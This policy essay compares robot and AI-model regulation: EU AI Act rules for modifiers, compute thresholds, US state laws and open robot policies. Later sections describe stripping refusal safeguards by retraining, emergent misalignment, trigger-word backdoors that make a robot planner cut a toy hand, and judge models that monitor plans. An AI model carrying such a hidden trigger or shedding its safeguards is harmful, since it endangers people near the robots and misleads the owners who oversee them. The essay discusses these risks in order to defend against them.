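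Cities could apply more of aviation's rules to robots in the street. They could require registration, a short test for operators and permission to enter crowded areas. They could also require robots to broadcast an identifier, so that a pedestrian knocked over by one could find out who was operating it. But Remote ID does not identify the software, so investigators would still need a tamper-resistant record from the robot.

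## Released model weights: the same question without a body

Drone law can put duties on the pilot because every flight has one. A company that publishes a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, has nobody comparable to rely on. It doesn't know who will download the file, what they will train the model to do or what machine they will connect it to.

Model developers also offer something like high-level and low-level access. A customer who uses a chatbot online sends requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter them, notice misuse and close the account. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own computer and can retrain it. A developer that releases weights enables changes it cannot supervise, as Unitree does when it sells joint-level access. The danger from most language models lies in what they write, but it becomes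 physical when someone connects one to a robot.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, its counterpart to the manufacturer. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, the European Commission's *Article 25* gives the current rules on when someone else becomes the provider. Any of these is enough:

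- They put their own name or trademark on the system.
- They substantially modify it, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a new purpose can by itself make whoever changed it the provider. The Machinery Regulation has no direct equivalent. If a robot that carried towels now handles knives, it probably does not count as substantially modified under that regulation, because the change requires no new guard.

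The AI Act also specifies when a modification counts as foreseen, which the Machinery Regulation leaves open. Under Article 3 of the Act, a modification is substantial only if the provider had not foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. The provider must therefore have assessed the change, not merely expected customers to make changes. This is the narrow reading of "foreseen" discussed earlier for robots.

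When someone else becomes a system's provider, the original provider no longer has a provider's duties for that system, but it must help the new one. Amendments made in 2026 specify that this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A similar rule would help someone who becomes a robot's manufacturer by replacing its balance controller. But the original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

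Article 25 also requires companies that supply components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information and help they will give. People who publish free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

None of this applies yet. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the high-risk rules start in late 2027 or 2028, and the EU's AI Office is still writing guidelines on substantial modification. Most robots will instead get their AI requirements through machinery law, so for them Article 25 is mainly a guide to the rules the Commission might write.

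### A threshold measured in computation

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act doesn't state when someone who modifies one of these models becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose a test based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, performed during training.

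A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A person who modifies it normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For many large language models, the Commission suggests this estimate:

C ≈ 6 P D

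- C is the training computation, in FLOP.
- P is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model.
- D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training.

Suppose a company releases a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the model took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A customer then retrains all the parameters on 300 million tokens about one subject.

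| Training | Tokens | Computation | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 100% |
| Customer's retraining | 300 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.002% |
| Threshold for becoming the provider | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 33% |
| Threshold if the customer cannot find out or estimate the original figure | 0.7 trillion | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 5% |

The guidelines assume that an H100, a common AI chip, can perform 989 trillion operations a second and that training uses half of this capacity. At that rate, one chip would finish the customer's retraining in about eight hours but need about 15 years to reach the ordinary threshold.

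The Machinery Regulation's test is whether a change creates a hazard that needs new protection, while this threshold measures how much work the change took. Someone can therefore remove a model's safeguards in an afternoon and stay far below the threshold, or exceed it by spending years of computing time making the model better at Portuguese.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier should become the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the most advanced models pose). This principle is closer to machinery law than the Commission's numerical threshold is. The threshold, a third of the computation used to train the original model, is an indicator that small firms can check easily, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach it. The Commission's *General FAQ* treats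 the threshold more strictly, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed it. Neither document binds the courts, although the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

For the most advanced models, the guidelines justify the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would alter the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should answer for them. A developer that releases an advanced model's weights should therefore expect people to retrain it cheaply, and should include that in its own risk assessment.

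A modifier who becomes the provider normally has to document only the modification and the new training data. This is a much lighter burden than under the Machinery Regulation, which can make someone who replaces one controller responsible for the whole robot. But if the original model had systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the modifier must also evaluate the new model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

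Developers who publish their weights under an open licence are exempt from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify. A qualifying licence may still prohibit specific dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate, but the developer has no practical way to stop someone who ignores it.

### Derived models in US state law

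California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also set a threshold based on computation, but theirs is 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times what was used to train the model in the example. Both count the computation used for later modifications as well as the original training. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's definition includes fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

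That wording is unclear when two developers are involved. Suppose a company releases a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a hobbyist retrains it for a day. The modified model seems to exceed the computing threshold, because the original training counts. But the law applies to a person who has "trained" such a model, and it is doubtful that a day of retraining makes the hobbyist that person. In any case, California reserves its heavier duties for large developers. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for those duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

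The first version of New York's law went further by also covering any model derived from a frontier model by distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Legislators removed that provision, so a small model that imitates a much larger one is now outside the law unless its own training exceeds the threshold. The Governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

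These laws would rarely matter to someone injured by a robot. California's covers catastrophic risks, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as foreseeable risks such as death or serious injury to at least 50 people, or $1 billion in damage. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

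### How well safeguards survive retraining

Developers usually train language models to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals depend on weights that a user can retrain, so they resemble a speed limit written into a robot's replaceable software. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) notes that safeguards added after the main training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps (weight updates) of hostile retraining.

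Users can also damage safeguards by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The effect was weaker in the open-weight models they tested. A firm that retrains a model for its own robots should test the safeguards again, even if the new data look harmless.

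A developer can try such changes itself before it releases the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the model family it released in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold.

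This test resembles a robot maker testing its hardware with the worst control policy it could write. But it covers only the methods available then. Someone may find a better way to retrain the model in 2027, and OpenAI won't be able to change the copies people have already downloaded.

### Removing the knowledge instead of the behaviour

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that retraining has less to restore. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about those threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

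The nearest equivalent in a robot to filtering a model's training data is fitting a weak motor. An owner can remove a software limit on torque by installing new firmware, but has to fit different hardware to get more torque than the motor can produce. Similarly, an attacker who wants a capability that filtering kept out of the model has to train the model to add it, rather than just disable a safeguard. This is still possible with enough data and computing time.

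The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A gentle robot arm likewise becomes dangerous when someone puts a knife in its gripper. In both cases, the safety of the component depends on what the integrator connects to it.

Hardware limits are easier to verify than the effects of filtering training data. An engineer can measure a motor's peak torque and know that no control policy will exceed it, but a developer who filters training data can only report how the model performed against the attacks tried so far.

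Filtering would also help less with robot policies than with biology. A kitchen robot needs to know how to find a knife, pick it up and cut with it. The same skill can injure a person, so a developer can't remove the dangerous use without removing the useful one. Safety has to depend more on limits on force and speed, and on sensors that detect people.

### Robot policies with released weights

In 2025, several companies released the weights of policies that people can retrain for their own robots.

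The US start-up Physical Intelligence published its vision-language-action model π0 through the code repository openpi. Openpi uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the work "as is" and disclaims warranties. Physical Intelligence warns users that it developed the model for its own robots and doesn't expect every attempt to adapt it to succeed. Some of the published versions are for a research set-up built around Franka's Panda arm. In that case, a laboratory that neither company has visited combines Franka's arm with Physical Intelligence's model.

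Hugging Face's SmolVLA has only about 450 million parameters, so it can run on ordinary computers. Hugging Face trained it on recordings uploaded by volunteers, mostly from a cheap arm called the SO-100, and released it under the same licence. Hobbyists can 3D-print and assemble the SO-100. The arm is small and weak, which limits the harm it can do, but one built this way may have no manufacturer in the usual sense and no safety functions except those its builder adds.

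NVIDIA's GR00T models are intended for humanoids, which can do more damage when given a bad command. NVIDIA showed the first version on a humanoid made by another company, Fourier. Buyers need to check the licence for the version they download, since permission to experiment doesn't always include permission to sell a product.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models probably don't cover a policy that outputs only joint movements. It doesn't meet the Commission's criterion because it generates no language, images or video, even if its developer built it from a language model. The Commission can make an exception for a model with unusually broad abilities. Otherwise, the duties fall mostly on the integrator in a factory, and perhaps on nobody in a home. A volunteer who publishes a policy for free is generally exempt from EU product liability.

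### A hidden trigger in a robot's planner

People usually discover a bad policy when it fails, but in October 2026, researchers from Binghamton University presented a planner that worked normally until someone gave it a secret word. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the researchers wanted to draw attention to the danger of letting language models instruct robots.

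*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) studied robots that get their plans, such as the steps for making coffee, from a large language model on a central server. Robot developers often adapt such a model to a particular job by training a small add-on and leaving the large model unchanged. The researchers assumed that an attacker either supplied the add-on's training data or had access to the training process. The attacker could not alter the large model or the robot, but could later get the secret word into an instruction.

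Researchers tested seven openly available language models on household tasks. When the instruction contained a trigger word, the tampered models produced between 97.3% and 100% of the intended harmful steps. Without the trigger, at least 99.4% of their plans were free of harmful steps. Tampered and clean versions of five models were also compared on six ordinary tasks in a household simulator. The tampered version had a slightly higher average success rate in every comparison, so an owner who tried both would have had no reason to prefer the clean one.

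The team then ran a tampered planner on a real robot arm, with a toy knife and a toy hand on the table. They asked it to serve an apple and included the trigger word in the request. The arm put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the toy hand. The demonstration was staged, but it showed that a robot can physically carry out a harmful plan. The tests did not include closed commercial models or tasks outside the home.

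The arm was a UR5e from Universal Robots. Limits on its speed and force might not have stopped it, since they don't make a knife safe. The table shows what each party could have noticed.

| Party | What it could check | Could it have caught the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the large model | Its own weights | No, because they were clean |
| Supplier of the add-on | The training data and training process | Yes, unless it was the attacker |
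| Robot's maker | The arm's speed, force and position | Probably not |
| Integrator | The add-on's origin, the plans, and the objects and people within reach | Yes, with extra checks |
| Owner | Everyday behaviour | No, until someone used the trigger |

If the supplier is careless or dishonest, the integrator is in the best position to take precautions. The simplest is to let the robot accept only a fixed list of tasks, so that a strange word never reaches the planner. This gives up much of the convenience of talking to a robot, but a factory may not need it.

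The integrator could also test the planner with odd words before using it. In a version with ten triggers, words other than the triggers set off the harmful plan up to 2.5% of the time. At that upper rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of exposing it. This is encouraging, but the 2.5% figure comes from one small, old model, and the harmful plan might be harder to expose if an attacker used fewer triggers.

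A third option is to have another model check each plan before the robot acts. To test this, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, took 750 ordinary household plans, wrote 91 harmful behaviours to add to them, and had six language models judge the plans. Some of the behaviours were spread over many steps, such as pouring detergent into a glass and later emptying the glass into a coffee maker.

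When the judge read the whole plan at once, the best model caught 95.5% of the harmful plans and the worst caught 50.7%. Checking one step at a time helped the weaker models but made the stronger ones raise too many false alarms. With the best model, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92.9% to 68.9%. It could flag a robot just for walking towards a bin. False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where nearly every plan is harmless, and an owner who gets too many of them will switch the judge off. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

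Some policies turn camera images directly into movement without producing a written plan, so a judge that reads plans can't help with them. *TMT* (2026) demonstrates attacks on such policies in simulation. When a particular mark or object appears in the camera image, the arm moves away from its task, carries the wrong item or opens its gripper. The paper proposes detecting these triggers while the robot is running.

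The study also shows that a developer can lose control of what its model makes a robot do even if it hosts the model itself instead of releasing the weights. The large model stayed on its server and nobody tampered with it, but a small add-on made by someone else created the danger. SmolVLA was trained on volunteers' recordings, which suggests how an attacker might supply bad data, although there is no evidence that anyone has done so.

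### Where the analogy breaks down

A company that releases model weights, like one that releases an open robot, cannot test beforehand what third parties will build. The parallel is weaker after release.

| | Robot with an open interface | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A serial number, and usually a seller with records | Unlimited identical copies, with no record of who has them |
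| Reach | People near one machine | Everyone who uses any copy |
| Correction | The maker can recall the robot or update its firmware | The developer can publish a new version but can't withdraw the old one |
| Limits below the replaceable software | Motors, firmware and safety circuits | None that the developer controls |

The last two rows matter most. A maker that discovers a dangerous flaw in its robot's joint-level interface can send an update, and most owners will probably install it. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model it has released can only ask people to delete their copies. Its main chance to prevent harm is before release, so there is good reason to expect it to test more at that point than a robot maker that can correct its mistakes later.

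In the Oxford Martin School article *AI robots can go rogue*, a researcher argues that nobody can build a physical cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges in real time. That is true of a robot helping in a kitchen, but a factory fence works however the robot behaves. There is no equivalent of the fence for a model that gives someone dangerous advice, whereas a model that controls a robot can hurt people only through motors that somebody built, installed and switched on.

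Released robot policies are easier to control than other released weights because an independent safety layer in the robot can limit a faulty policy even when nobody can recall it. A hobbyist's home-built arm may have no such layer.

Copied weights would also be easier to trace if a robot's tamper-resistant record included a hash of each policy it ran. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters even one number in it. An investigator could use the hash to tell whether the robot was running the published version of π0 or a modified one, but not to identify who made the changes.
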